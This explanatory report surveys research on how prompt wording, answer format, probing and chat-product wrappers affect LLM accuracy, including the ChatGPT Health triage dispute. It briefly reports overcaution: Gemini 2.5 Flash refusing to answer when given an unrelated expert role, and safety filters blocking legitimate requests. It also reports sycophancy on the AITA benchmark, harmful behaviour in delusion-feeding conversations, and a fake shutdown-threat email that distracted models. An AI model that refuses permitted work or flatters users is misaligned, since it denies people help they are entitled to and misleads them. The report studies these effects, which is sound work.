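The same report compares "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". Over all 198 questions, the choice of opening made no significant difference to GPT-4o's performance under any of the three thresholds. But the polite version scored 61 points higher on one question and 63 points lower on another, differences far too large to be chance with 100 tries each. Nobody has an explanation that would let a user predict which questions benefit from "please".

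Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that none of the threats and bribes they tried had a reliable effect across five models, although Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better under threat. The prompts included a promise of a trillion-dollar tip and a threat to kick a puppy. They tested the models on GPQA Diamond and on 100 engineering questions with ten options each, with 25 tries per question.

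One exception was a story about a mother's cancer treatment and a billion-dollar reward, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by almost 10 points. A fake email threatening to shut the model down lowered two Gemini models' scores on the same questions, because the models discussed the email instead of answering. Scores on single questions again changed by up to 36 points. But with only 25 tries per prompt and hundreds of questions, a few changes of that size could be chance if they come from one model.

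AI companies have recommended giving the model a role, such as "You are a world-class Python developer" in OpenAI's developer materials. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on GPQA Diamond and 300 other difficult questions, without solved examples. Expert roles did not reliably improve accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. Gemini 2.0 Flash was again an exception and gained up to about 9 points on the 300 other questions. Telling a model to be a toddler or a layperson often lowered its score.

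When told to act as an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 tries, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

People who type a complete question into a chat interface probably lose very little by leaving out these phrases. The models in these reports are now old, and newer ones could respond differently, but no phrase worked consistently even across the models of 2024 and 2025.

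### ChatGPT Health and the 51.6% figure

In February 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the case required. According to Pulse Today, a British news site for doctors, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

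Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed criticism in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, for which they reran the released cases on other models. The original test used 30 pairs of patient descriptions. One description in each pair included data such as vital signs or laboratory results, and the other gave only symptoms and history. Each description had 16 variants that, for example, changed the patient's race and gender or added an obstacle to getting care.

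The prompt was much like an exam question. ChatGPT Health had to choose A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department now). It had to use only the information in the message, choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first, and give a short explanation and a confidence score.

Only four of the 60 descriptions had D as the sole acceptable answer, and the 51.6% comes entirely from those four. Two describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body has too little insulin. With 16 variants each, they produced 64 responses, 33 of which recommended care that was not urgent enough.

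ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses (88%) and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 (16%). The combined rate of 51.6% hides this difference. It is also based on four cases, none of which involved classic emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation* notes that the product identified those correctly.

The asthma label is open to dispute. The patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and a physician on Fraile Navarro's team did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer. That is one doctor's opinion, but most of the headline rate depends on whether it is right.

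Some of the errors probably reflect a real weakness in the models. Epocrates reports that adding a remark that played down the symptoms strongly shifted ChatGPT Health towards less urgent advice, with an odds ratio of 11.7. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found a similar effect in Claude Opus 4.6. When the ketoacidosis case included no laboratory results, the model sent the patient to the emergency department in all eight variants without such a remark, but in only one of the eight with it. Real patients and their relatives often play down symptoms, so a better answer format would not remove this problem.

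Under-triage rates on other emergency cases are very different from those in the ChatGPT Health test. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. Of 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8 and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. The two studies used different models and different cases, so these numbers don't show how much each contributes to the difference in rates.

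### The first replication: forced letters did worse

Fraile Navarro's team ran two studies. The first tested five models on 17 new cases, which language models had written under a physician's direction. In one condition, the five models received patient-style messages with the exam instructions and had to choose a letter. In the other, they received the same messages without those instructions or a system prompt and replied freely. Two language models then converted each free-text answer into a letter. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam format and 70.1% without it.

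The largest effect came from one asthma case that called for emergency care. The researchers changed only the answer format and ran each version 25 times.

| Model | Right with a forced letter | Right in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

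GPT-5.2 evidently could recognise this emergency, since it recommended emergency care every time it replied in its own words. A tester who saw only its letter answers would have concluded that it usually could not. The test format therefore greatly understated how often a user would have been told to seek emergency care.

GPT-5.2 did not always miss emergencies when it had to answer with a letter. With the exam prompt unchanged, it chose the emergency department in all 16 variants of the original study's symptom-only asthma case and all 16 of the ketoacidosis case. Claude Opus 4.6, which had a perfect score on the new asthma case, chose the emergency department in only 7 of the 16 asthma variants and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis variants. Wording also affected forced-letter answers. When the new asthma case was written as a very short patient message, all five models chose the right letter in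 all five of their tries.

### The second replication: free text did slightly worse

The second study tested six models on the basic variant of each of the original team's 60 descriptions. A language model rewrote every description as a message from a patient, keeping all the facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had altered the content or the urgency. They then varied the wording and the answer format separately.

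| Wording and answer format | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage on the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, exam format | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's message, one letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

On the patient's message, free text was the most natural format but scored lowest, almost 6 points below the score when the model had to answer the same message with a letter. On the original wording, changing from exam format to free text made no significant difference.

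The emergency column should be read cautiously because it still depends on four descriptions. Its 50.0% figure is close to the original study's headline rate, but the judges scored all the free-text answers behind it as C, and none recommended waiting longer than 48 hours. For the ketoacidosis patient without laboratory results, a typical reply said that the symptoms looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately and be seen that day. It advised going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not check them.

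The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore such conditions, so they usually scored this kind of advice as C. When the models had to answer the same message with one letter, they chose D every time. About 60% of all free-text replies in the study gave advice that depended on something the model didn't know, and 37% included at least one direct question to the patient.

Part of the difference could still come from the advice itself. The models produced the letters and the free-text replies in separate runs, so a model may have recommended more urgent care when it had to choose a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate this from the effect of scoring. A frightened patient who reads a plan with several conditions might also act differently from one who reads only "go to the emergency department now".

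In a further experiment, the researchers put a long instruction before each patient's message, asking the model to reason like an experienced clinician and then choose one of four categories. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant gave an acceptable answer in 90.0% of cases, up from 74.2% in plain free text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.8% to 66.7%. Each figure with the instruction comes from a single run. Much of GPT-5.3's gain may come from having to choose a category, since it had already reached 86.7% when it had to answer with a letter but wasn't given the long instruction.

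### Why the two replications disagree

Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons for the change of direction. The cases were different, and one of the first study's two patient-style versions left out measurements. The first study removed the system prompt and the exam format together, whereas the second changed one thing at a time. Most important, in their view, somebody has to reduce a free-text answer to a letter before scoring it, which can lose useful detail.

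That last reason explains how free text could lose points in the second study, but not why it scored higher in the first, where judges also converted the answers into letters. The difference between the cases seems a better explanation. In the first study's asthma case, the models recommended emergency care outright, which left the judges little to decide. The original study's emergencies more often led to conditional advice, for which the scoring rule mattered a great deal.

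The effect also varies between models. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller open models on the same 60 cases. Multiple choice raised the scores of a Qwen model and the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, but lowered the score of the 4-billion-parameter version. Changing which letter stood for which recommendation brought the smaller Gemma back to about its free-text accuracy, so it seems to have had more trouble with the letters than with the medicine.

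The researchers also looked at activity inside these models. Patterns associated with medical concepts were active while the models read the case, whichever answer format followed, but inactive when a model produced its answer letter. This fits the idea that the answer format interferes after the model has read and processed the case. However, this evidence comes from small open models, and the much larger ones behind commercial products may work differently.

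### What neither side tested

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health only with the exam prompt. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried more natural prompts, but they used general models through the API because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. Nobody in this dispute has measured how ChatGPT Health responds to the same cases when a patient describes them in an ordinary message. OpenAI is right that the original test was unlike normal use, but this does not show that normal use is safer.

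The second replication also left out most of the original variants. In the basic variant, ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four emergencies, so it is fairer to compare the replication's 16.7% with 25% than with 51.6%. With four cases, one different answer would change that 25% to 0% or 50%.

No real patients took part, and no model received a reply to its questions. A person who reads "check your ketones now" may do so and report the result, or may not know what ketones are. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with follow-up messages the most important missing experiment. They suggest writing the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can request a glucose reading and receive it before having to decide.

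## Tests for facts a model holds but does not state

A model that answers a question incorrectly may still hold the fact, and no number of failed prompts can rule this out, because another prompt might succeed. Researchers can also ask the same question hundreds of times and check whether the right answer ever appears, or examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

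### Asking the same question many times

In repeated sampling, a tester asks a model the same question many times and compares each reply with the correct answer. Even an answer that the model gives once in 1,000 tries on average has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 replies.

Luck can also produce a right answer. A model that guesses evenly among 50 possible years will name the correct year at least once in 100 samples about 87% of the time. The method is more informative for questions with far more plausible answers, such as whom somebody married. The method can also miss a fact, because a model may recognise an answer that never appears in its samples.

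### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as its input. Researchers build and test one as follows:

1. They run a question and a candidate answer through the model and record the activations at one layer, which is one stage of the model's computation. This gives a list of several thousand numbers.
2. They repeat this for many questions and answers, and label each answer right or wrong.
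3. A program finds a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones.
4. They apply the same weights to new questions. If right answers still tend to get higher sums, the activations contain information about which answers are right.

The language model itself stays the same throughout.

### Knowledge as ranking

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods. It pairs every right answer to a question with every wrong one, and defines knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities (external knowledge) or from its activations (internal knowledge). A model has hidden knowledge if its internal figure is higher than every external one.

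Here are invented scores for the question about the planet with the shortest day.

| Candidate answer | Right? | Probability that the model writes it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | no | 60% | 0.20 |
| Saturn | no | 25% | 0.35 |
| Jupiter | yes | 10% | 0.70 |
| Earth | no | 3% | 0.05 |
| The planet Jupiter | yes | 1% | 0.30 |

Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. The model's probabilities rank "Jupiter" above only "Earth", and "The planet Jupiter" above none of the wrong answers, so external knowledge is 1/6, or 17%. The probe ranks "Jupiter" above all three wrong answers and "The planet Jupiter" above two, so internal knowledge is 5/6, or 83%. A user who asked this model the question once would still have about a 90% chance of getting a wrong answer.

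Gekhman and colleagues tested chat versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used roughly 1,700 questions about whom a person married, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which label represented a musician. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing.

For every model and every kind of question, the probe ranked the answers better than any external measure. On average it scored 40% higher than the best external measure, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These are relative figures, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. The best external measure came from showing the model a proposed answer and asking whether it was correct, which suggests that these models are better at checking answers than at producing them.

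On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9%, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never written it. The share was 7.2% under stricter criteria, which included the model giving the correct answer a probability below 1%.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. It never wrote the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", though it occasionally wrote "Volvo". The probe ranked both above all the wrong answers, but it gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465 out of 1. Taken alone, that score means the answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Gekhman and colleagues say that in such cases a model can "know an answer perfectly", which seems too strong when the correct answer has a low score and the wrong ones merely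 score lower.

Hidden knowledge is also hard to use. The models' most likely answers were right on 21.2% of the questions. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to only 23.7%, although a right answer was available for about 44% of the questions.

The prompts asked only for a name, without solved examples or reasoning, and Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that a more carefully written instruction might have worked much better. The study shows that 1,000 attempts with a plain prompt can fail to produce a fact that the activations reflect, but not that every prompt would fail.

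### Whether the probe learns the task itself

Because a probe learns from labelled examples, it may pick up the task from them instead of revealing what the model knows. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed assigning random labels to words and training the same kind of probe to predict them. The language model can't know these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. If a probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the random one, its high accuracy is little evidence of what the model knows. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, notes that more complex probes may reach high accuracy by memorising.

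Gekhman and colleagues used a simple probe, which has less room to memorise, and kept the test facts out of its training set. They took the wrong training answers from the model's own samples, because made-up ones might have taught the probe only which answers the model assigns low probability. They also trained it on questions the model had answered correctly, so that it would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones instead of spotting easy questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) provides further evidence against pure memorisation. It reports that probes trained on one set of factual questions also work on others, though they generally fail on different kinds of task.

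Other controls have weakened such claims. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes of a different model's activations did about as well overall, apparently because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions where the two models differed, probes of the model's own activations did about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics.

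In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), a very small model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and half of those answers were wrong. A probe could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones very well, but the model's output probabilities separated them nearly as well. The model was so biased towards "yes" that the differences in probability never changed its answer. Correcting this bias with a single number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and so did putting four solved examples in the prompt. In this case, a few-shot prompt could bring out most of what had looked like hidden knowledge.

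That explanation doesn't fit *Inside-Out* well. A general bias towards "yes" raises the score of every candidate answer to a question without changing their order, and Gekhman and colleagues measured only the order. Small models therefore do seem to have some hidden knowledge, although how much depends on the model and on how good the external measures are.

### Missing facts and failed recall in newer models

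Outsiders cannot train a probe on GPT-5, because OpenAI doesn't release its activations. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used only the models' answers. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, including where the band Oasis played its first gig.

To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, then either had it continue the text or asked it a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the text. Two asked where Oasis first played, in different words, and two asked which band first played at that club. A model had eight attempts at each question and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

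The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning, and 11–12% even with reasoning. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Missing facts were still the main problem for small models. The smallest Gemma 3 model lacked 85% of the facts.

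The definitions make the gap between storage and recall look larger than a user would find it. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the questions followed the order of the article and 74% when they reversed it, so a user who only asked where Oasis first played would see fewer failures than the headline figure suggests.

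Models are also more likely to have stored facts from Wikipedia, since developers are likely to give it priority in training. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) argues that a model with limited storage must lose or distort some of the unrelated facts it has seen. Missing facts probably cause a larger share of the errors on material outside an encyclopedia.

Calderon and colleagues compared questions worded like the article with more naturally worded ones and found no significant difference. A skilled prompter might recover more facts by supplying the surrounding text, but would need the article, which already contains those facts.

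### Reasoning before the answer

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues found the models had stored but did not recall directly. This is surprising because questions such as where a band first played don't require any inference.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in three models and took up to 100 samples per question. With reasoning on, the samples included a right answer for more questions in every comparison, and for nearly twice as many in one.

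Extra computation accounts for part of the benefit of reasoning. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a set of hard factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Recalling related facts also helps. The model got the tenth king of Nepal wrong without reasoning, but gave the right name after listing the kings in order.

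False claims about related facts can mislead the model. On the hard questions, 41.4% of answers were right when all the factual claims in the reasoning were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Question difficulty explains some of the difference, but a gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

A prompt adds little once reasoning is on. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, to think step by step improved its recall by about one percentage point. Users whose chat product has reasoning switched on should therefore get most of the benefit of reasoning, even if they don't know how to write a prompt.

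### What prompting can and cannot recover

*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 quiz questions that a model answered correctly before further training and incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3% of cases, the new answer was incorrect only because it was too long or in the wrong form. A prompt with four solved examples recovered 90.0% of the lost answers.

Other errors remain even with such a prompt. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) included solved examples in the prompts for 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They then started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer. For answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model.

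The first token is a strong hint, since someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore also tried wrong beginnings to which four of the models had given about the same probability as the right one. These models continued the right beginning more confidently than the wrong one in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, so the corrections seem to reflect a mixture of knowledge and guessing. A user who doesn't know the answer also can't supply its first token.

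Further training can bring out answers that ordinary prompting misses. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers to factual questions, then tested them on different facts. On Natural Questions, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 34.6% to 49.6%. Some of the gain may come from learning how detailed the answers should be. But when the researchers sampled some of the models 256 times per question before training, the answers that training later brought out had usually appeared at least once, so training seems mainly to have made rare correct answers common. For the smaller models, taking the most frequent of 32 answers barely helped, and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped much less than training did.

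An expert could collect hundreds of answers and check each against a reference work, but the reference work alone would have answered the question. Neither skilled prompters nor casual users can get facts that no practical prompt brings out. Such facts lower both the best-prompt score, B, and the user score, U, so they can't explain why users do worse than the test.

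## Audits that put the same questions to the API and the chat product

A chat product can give a worse answer than the API to the same question. In the spring of 2026, Wang and colleagues collected about 102,000 responses to identical prompts sent to both. Accuracy in the chat interface was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, which is the best estimate so far of the interface difference (A − C). More than a third of that average comes from a test of flattery. On the benchmarks that mainly test knowledge, the drop was closer to 2 points with web search switched off.

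### What comes between the message and the model

The software around the model in a chat product can change an answer in several ways, and the user sees few of them.

| Part of the product | How it can change an answer |
|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction to keep replies short may lead the model to skip its working. An instruction to be warm may make it agree with a user who is wrong. |
| Routing | The product may pass the message to a smaller model, or to one that answers without reasoning first. |
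| Web search and other tools | The model can look up a fact it lacks, or repeat an error from a bad page. |
| Memory and custom instructions | After earlier chats about orbits, the model may take "whats the fastest planet" to be about orbital speed and answer Mercury. |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | The provider decides how much chance goes into each reply and how long the model may reason. |
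| Filters | A safety check may block a harmless question. |

OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes routing and filters of this kind. When subscribers to the $200 plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to an older model, GPT-5.6, so the same person could ask the same question on Monday and Friday and get answers from different models. OpenAI also runs real-time checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests, and it acknowledges that these checks occasionally affect legitimate requests.

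An outside tester can hold some of these things constant and vary others, but cannot see exactly which version of the model answered or how the servers handled the request.

### How the audit worked

Wang and colleagues tested seven systems: ChatGPT with GPT-5.3 Instant and with GPT-5.4 Thinking, three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes. They paired each with the closest API model, based on the provider's documentation and the names shown in the product.

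The questions came from nine benchmarks. Running every item from the six older benchmarks through a website would have taken too long, so the researchers used a published selection of 858 especially informative items. They added 200 questions about expert-level facts, 200 about social stereotypes and 100 pairs of posts about personal disputes.

Software operated the real chat websites in a Chrome browser and entered each prompt in the chat box. It waited until all the browser and API sessions were ready, then submitted the prompts within seconds of each other, so a model update was unlikely to come between the browser and API submissions. It submitted each prompt five times through the website and five times through the API. The researchers turned off memory and other personalisation, used one subscription tier per provider and scored both sets of responses with the same program. They checked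 1,280 of the scored responses by hand and disagreed with the program on 17.

They also turned off web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's search can't be turned off, so they began every Gemini prompt, through both the API and the chat product, with a request not to use it.

The paper's appendices contradict each other about whether the stereotype questions were all asked in one long conversation or each in a new one. The choice probably made little difference. In a separate run with a new conversation for every question, Claude Haiku scored 83.1%, compared with 84.0% in the main run, and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 93.7%, compared with 93.9%.

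### Lower accuracy and less consistent answers

All seven systems did better through the API. The last two columns show how often two runs of the same question agreed, meaning both answers were right or both were wrong.

| System | API's lead in accuracy (points) | Agreement, API | Agreement, chat interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fast | 4.3 | 97.1% | 96.1% |
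| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 1.9 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

The average gap of 3.4 points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. In 63 comparisons, covering seven systems on nine benchmarks, the API scored higher in 52, lower in seven, and practically the same in four. After a correction for the number of tests, 42 differences were statistically significant. Only two of those favoured the chat interface, and both involved GPT-5.3 Instant.

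On average, two runs of the same question agreed 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% in the chat interface. Most of that difference comes from ChatGPT. Claude and Gemini were nearly as consistent in the chat interface as through the API.

Wang and colleagues compare the loss to "downgrading a full model version". They base this on GPT-5.4 Thinking, which lost 5.0 points when it moved from the API to the chat interface, similar to the average difference of 4.5 points per benchmark between the API scores of GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off. But that average counts differences in either direction, and the newer model scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks, so this pair is a poor illustration of what a user loses with an older version.

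The order of the seven systems also changed between the API and the chat product. The rank correlation averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks, where 1 would mean the same order. It was only 0.07 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but all seven API scores there lay between 97.9% and 99.1%, so a handful of answers could reorder the list. On the expert-level facts, where API scores ran from 14% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96. An API leaderboard is probably a decent guide to which chat product knows more, as long as the systems differ by more than a point or two.

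### How much of the loss concerns knowledge

The loss varied a great deal by benchmark. These are averages over the seven systems.

| Benchmark and what it tests | Solved examples in the prompt | API | Chat interface | API's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC: school science | 25 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.4 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation | 10 | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.9 |
| MMLU: academic subjects | 5 | 94.7% | 93.2% | 1.5 |
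| GSM8K: school word problems | 5 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 1.7 |
| BBQ: social stereotypes | none | 93.3% | 91.1% | 2.2 |
| TruthfulQA: common misconceptions | none | 92.0% | 89.1% | 2.9 |
| AA-Omniscience: expert-level facts | none | 49.9% | 46.0% | 3.9 |
| WinoGrande: working out what a sentence refers to | none | 93.8% | 88.5% | 5.3 |
| AITA: siding with whoever asks | none | 79.1% | 67.2% | 11.9 |

AITA tests sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It uses posts from an internet forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post is paired with a rewritten version in which the poster is at fault. A model fails a pair if it tells both posters that they did nothing wrong. Claude Haiku passed 72.6% of the pairs through the API and 44.2% in the chat interface, the largest gap in the audit.

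Without AITA, the average loss falls from 3.4 points to about 2.3. It is 1.9 points across ARC, MMLU and AA-Omniscience, the three benchmarks closest to tests of knowledge. AA-Omniscience is probably the best of these for judging what a user gets, because its questions are hard and the model must answer in its own words instead of choosing from options. The average loss on AA-Omniscience is 3.9 points, but it ranges from 1.7 for both GPT-5.3 Instant and Gemini's thinking mode to 9.8 for Gemini's fast mode.

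One system accounts for much of the WinoGrande figure. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in the chat interface, while the other six systems lost about 3 points on average. GPT-5.4's loss also varied across the five runs, with a standard deviation of roughly 11 points. A consistent effect of the product would not normally vary that much, so something may have gone wrong in some runs, or ChatGPT may have handled some runs differently from others.

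Four of the nine benchmarks put solved examples in the prompt, and hardly any chat user would include the 25 solved science questions that one of them uses. The average loss was 1.1 points on those four and 3.6 on the four zero-shot benchmarks other than AITA. Perhaps the examples make a model behave the same way through the API and the chat interface, in which case the interface would lower performance on questions typed without examples by more than the overall average suggests. But the two groups of benchmarks also test different things, and nobody has sent the same questions through both the API and the chat interface with and without examples.

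### Why copied system prompts did not close the gap

The most obvious possible explanation is the system prompt, because an API request contains none unless the developer adds one. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating versions of the providers' system prompts to the API requests for five of the seven systems and reran the benchmarks.

Agreement between answers from different runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, which was not significantly different from the 94.8% in the chat interface. Accuracy also changed, but often in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount.

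| System and benchmark | API | API with copied prompt | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (fast), WinoGrande | 97.0% | 92.2% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (fast), AA-Omniscience | 63.1% | 55.5% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (fast), AITA | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3% | 63.0% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, AA-Omniscience | 44.9% | 49.7% | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AITA | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |

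The copied prompt accounts for nearly all of Gemini fast mode's loss on WinoGrande and most of its loss on expert-level facts. For the two Claude models in the table, the prompt moved the API score further from the chat score. It also lowered GPT-5.3's HellaSwag score by 25 points, a drop that did not occur in ChatGPT. The copied text may be outdated or incomplete, or something else in the product may offset its effect.

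If the chat interface scores 4 points below the API on one benchmark and 4 points above it on another, the signed gaps average zero, but the absolute gaps, which ignore direction, average 4. In the paper's benchmark-level results for the five systems, the copied system prompts cut the average signed gap from 3.4 points to about 0.5, while the average absolute gap rose from 3.8 to 4.2. The prompts had made some API scores too low and others too high, and these errors mostly cancelled in the signed average. The signed average alone therefore overstates how much of the difference the system prompts explain.

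Wang and colleagues report absolute gaps of 6.5 and 6.4 points. These figures are higher than a plain average of the results in their appendix, but they also show no real improvement.

The match in consistency is weaker evidence than a match in accuracy on each benchmark would be. Two sets of answers can vary equally and still be wrong on different questions. Almost any long block of instructions about tone, formatting and tools might make a model's answers vary more, because it adds text besides the question that can affect them. Matching the product's accuracy on each benchmark would require instructions much closer to its real ones.

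The researchers also varied the randomness of the replies and the amount of reasoning in four API models. Changing the randomness made no significant difference. Changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in one of eight tests, in which GPT-5.4's HellaSwag scores varied by 2.2 points. They ran these experiments only on BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gaps were already fairly small, so these settings could still matter on AITA or AA-Omniscience.

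Less reasoning cannot explain GPT-5.4's 75.0% score on WinoGrande, because the model scored 85.4% through the API even with reasoning turned off.

### What an outsider cannot rule out

The biggest uncertainty is whether the API and the chat product served the same model. A company can keep several checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model's weights, under one public name, and serve one to developers and another to the public. Wang and colleagues could not check this. If the checkpoints did differ, some of what looks like an effect of the interface is a difference between models. Users would get the lower score in either case, but the remedy would differ, since adjusting a system prompt can't turn one checkpoint into another.

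All the accounts were paid (ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Pro and Google AI Pro), and providers may treat free accounts differently. The prompts were test questions, and the researchers note that a product's components could behave differently in longer, more natural conversations. Newer models have since overtaken all seven systems.

The choice of benchmarks also made it easier to find a loss than a gain. A model that scores 99% through the API can lose many points in the chat interface but gain only one. Seven of the nine benchmarks had average API scores above 90%. Wang and colleagues chose the older benchmarks partly because they would be sensitive to drops.

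Audits of behaviour other than accuracy found more harmful behaviour sometimes in the API and sometimes in the chat product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of behaviour, some harmful and some protective, in conversations that could feed a user's delusions. GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT referred people to help 40 times as often. Safety tests run only through the API would therefore have made GPT-4o look more dangerous than it was in ChatGPT. With GPT-5 the difference was much smaller, and the chat interface showed more harmful behaviour than the API.

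*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires through both the API and the chat product. The API versions scored lower on hostility, although one might expect a consumer product to have stronger restrictions. Questionnaires designed for people are an odd way to test a language model, but the result is another sign that we can't assume the chat product is gentler.

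### What web search could add

Web search is the strongest reason to expect a chat product to beat the bare model, but the Stanford audit deliberately excluded it. That was the right choice for isolating the rest of the interface, though it means the 3.4-point figure applies to a product without one of its most useful parts.

Access to live information clearly changes the answers to some questions. In a sample exchange OpenAI published in August 2026, a user asks whether they can cycle to the beach after work without getting soaked, and ChatGPT replies with that day's forecast, including the wind speed. A model without live information could only have described the usual weather.

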